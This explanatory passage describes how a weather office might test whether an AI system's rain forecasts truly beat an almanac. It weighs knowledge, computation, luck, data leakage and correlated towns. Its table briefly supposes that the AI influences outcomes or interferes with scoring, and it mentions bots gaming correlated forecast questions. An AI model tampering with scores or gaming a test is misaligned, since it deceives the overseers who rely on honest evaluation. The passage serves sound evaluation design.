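Suppose the weather office picks ten towns and asks before each of ten months whether each town will get more rain than its historical median. The almanac gives a probability of 50% every time. An AI system with far more computing power than the office gives either 75% or 25% and is on the right side of 50% for 70 of the 100 questions. Each right answer multiplies its score R by 1.5 and each wrong one halves it, so R ends at about 2,000, which is above the 1,000 needed to pass.

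| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The lead continues on new questions with secret forecasts, but shrinks when the system loses its weather data |
| Computation | The lead disappears when the system keeps its data but gets a thousandth of the computing power |
| Luck | The lead disappears on new questions, although the system and the conditions are the same |
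| Leakage | The lead disappears when the system has to answer before any of the rain has fallen or been recorded |
| Influence on the outcome | The system does better when the office publishes its forecasts than when it keeps them secret |
| Interference | An independent office gets a lower score from its own copies of the forecasts and its own rain gauges |

The office should rule out interference first, because every other comparison depends on correct scores. It should then check when the forecasts arrived. If it accepted them until the 20th of the month, about two thirds of the rain could already have fallen.

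Luck is a more plausible explanation than it may seem from the score. If all 100 outcomes were independent, someone guessing at random would get at least 70 right about once in 25,000 attempts. But nearby towns tend to have wet months together. If all ten towns always matched, the test would contain only ten independent outcomes, and someone who tossed one coin a month and used it for all ten towns would have a 17% chance of getting at least seven months right. The 1-in-1,000 limit on passing by luck wouldn't apply, because the almanac's 50% for the second town would be wrong once the first town's result was known.

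Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasting contests, where a bot can bet on one election result and answer every related question to match. To avoid this problem, the office could repeat the test with towns so far apart that their weather is nearly independent. The system has about a 90% chance of passing again if its 75% forecasts are accurate.

Knowledge and computation are harder to separate, because a system may need both to turn measurements into a forecast. The office could run one version with less computing power and another with less data. If only the version with less computing power loses its lead, the system probably found a pattern in data that the office also had. Given what AI systems have recently achieved in mathematics, the office shouldn't dismiss this explanation just because its own staff couldn't find the pattern. It could then replace the rain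 gauges with gauges of a different model. If the lead disappears, the system had learned how the old gauges behaved rather than how the weather behaves.
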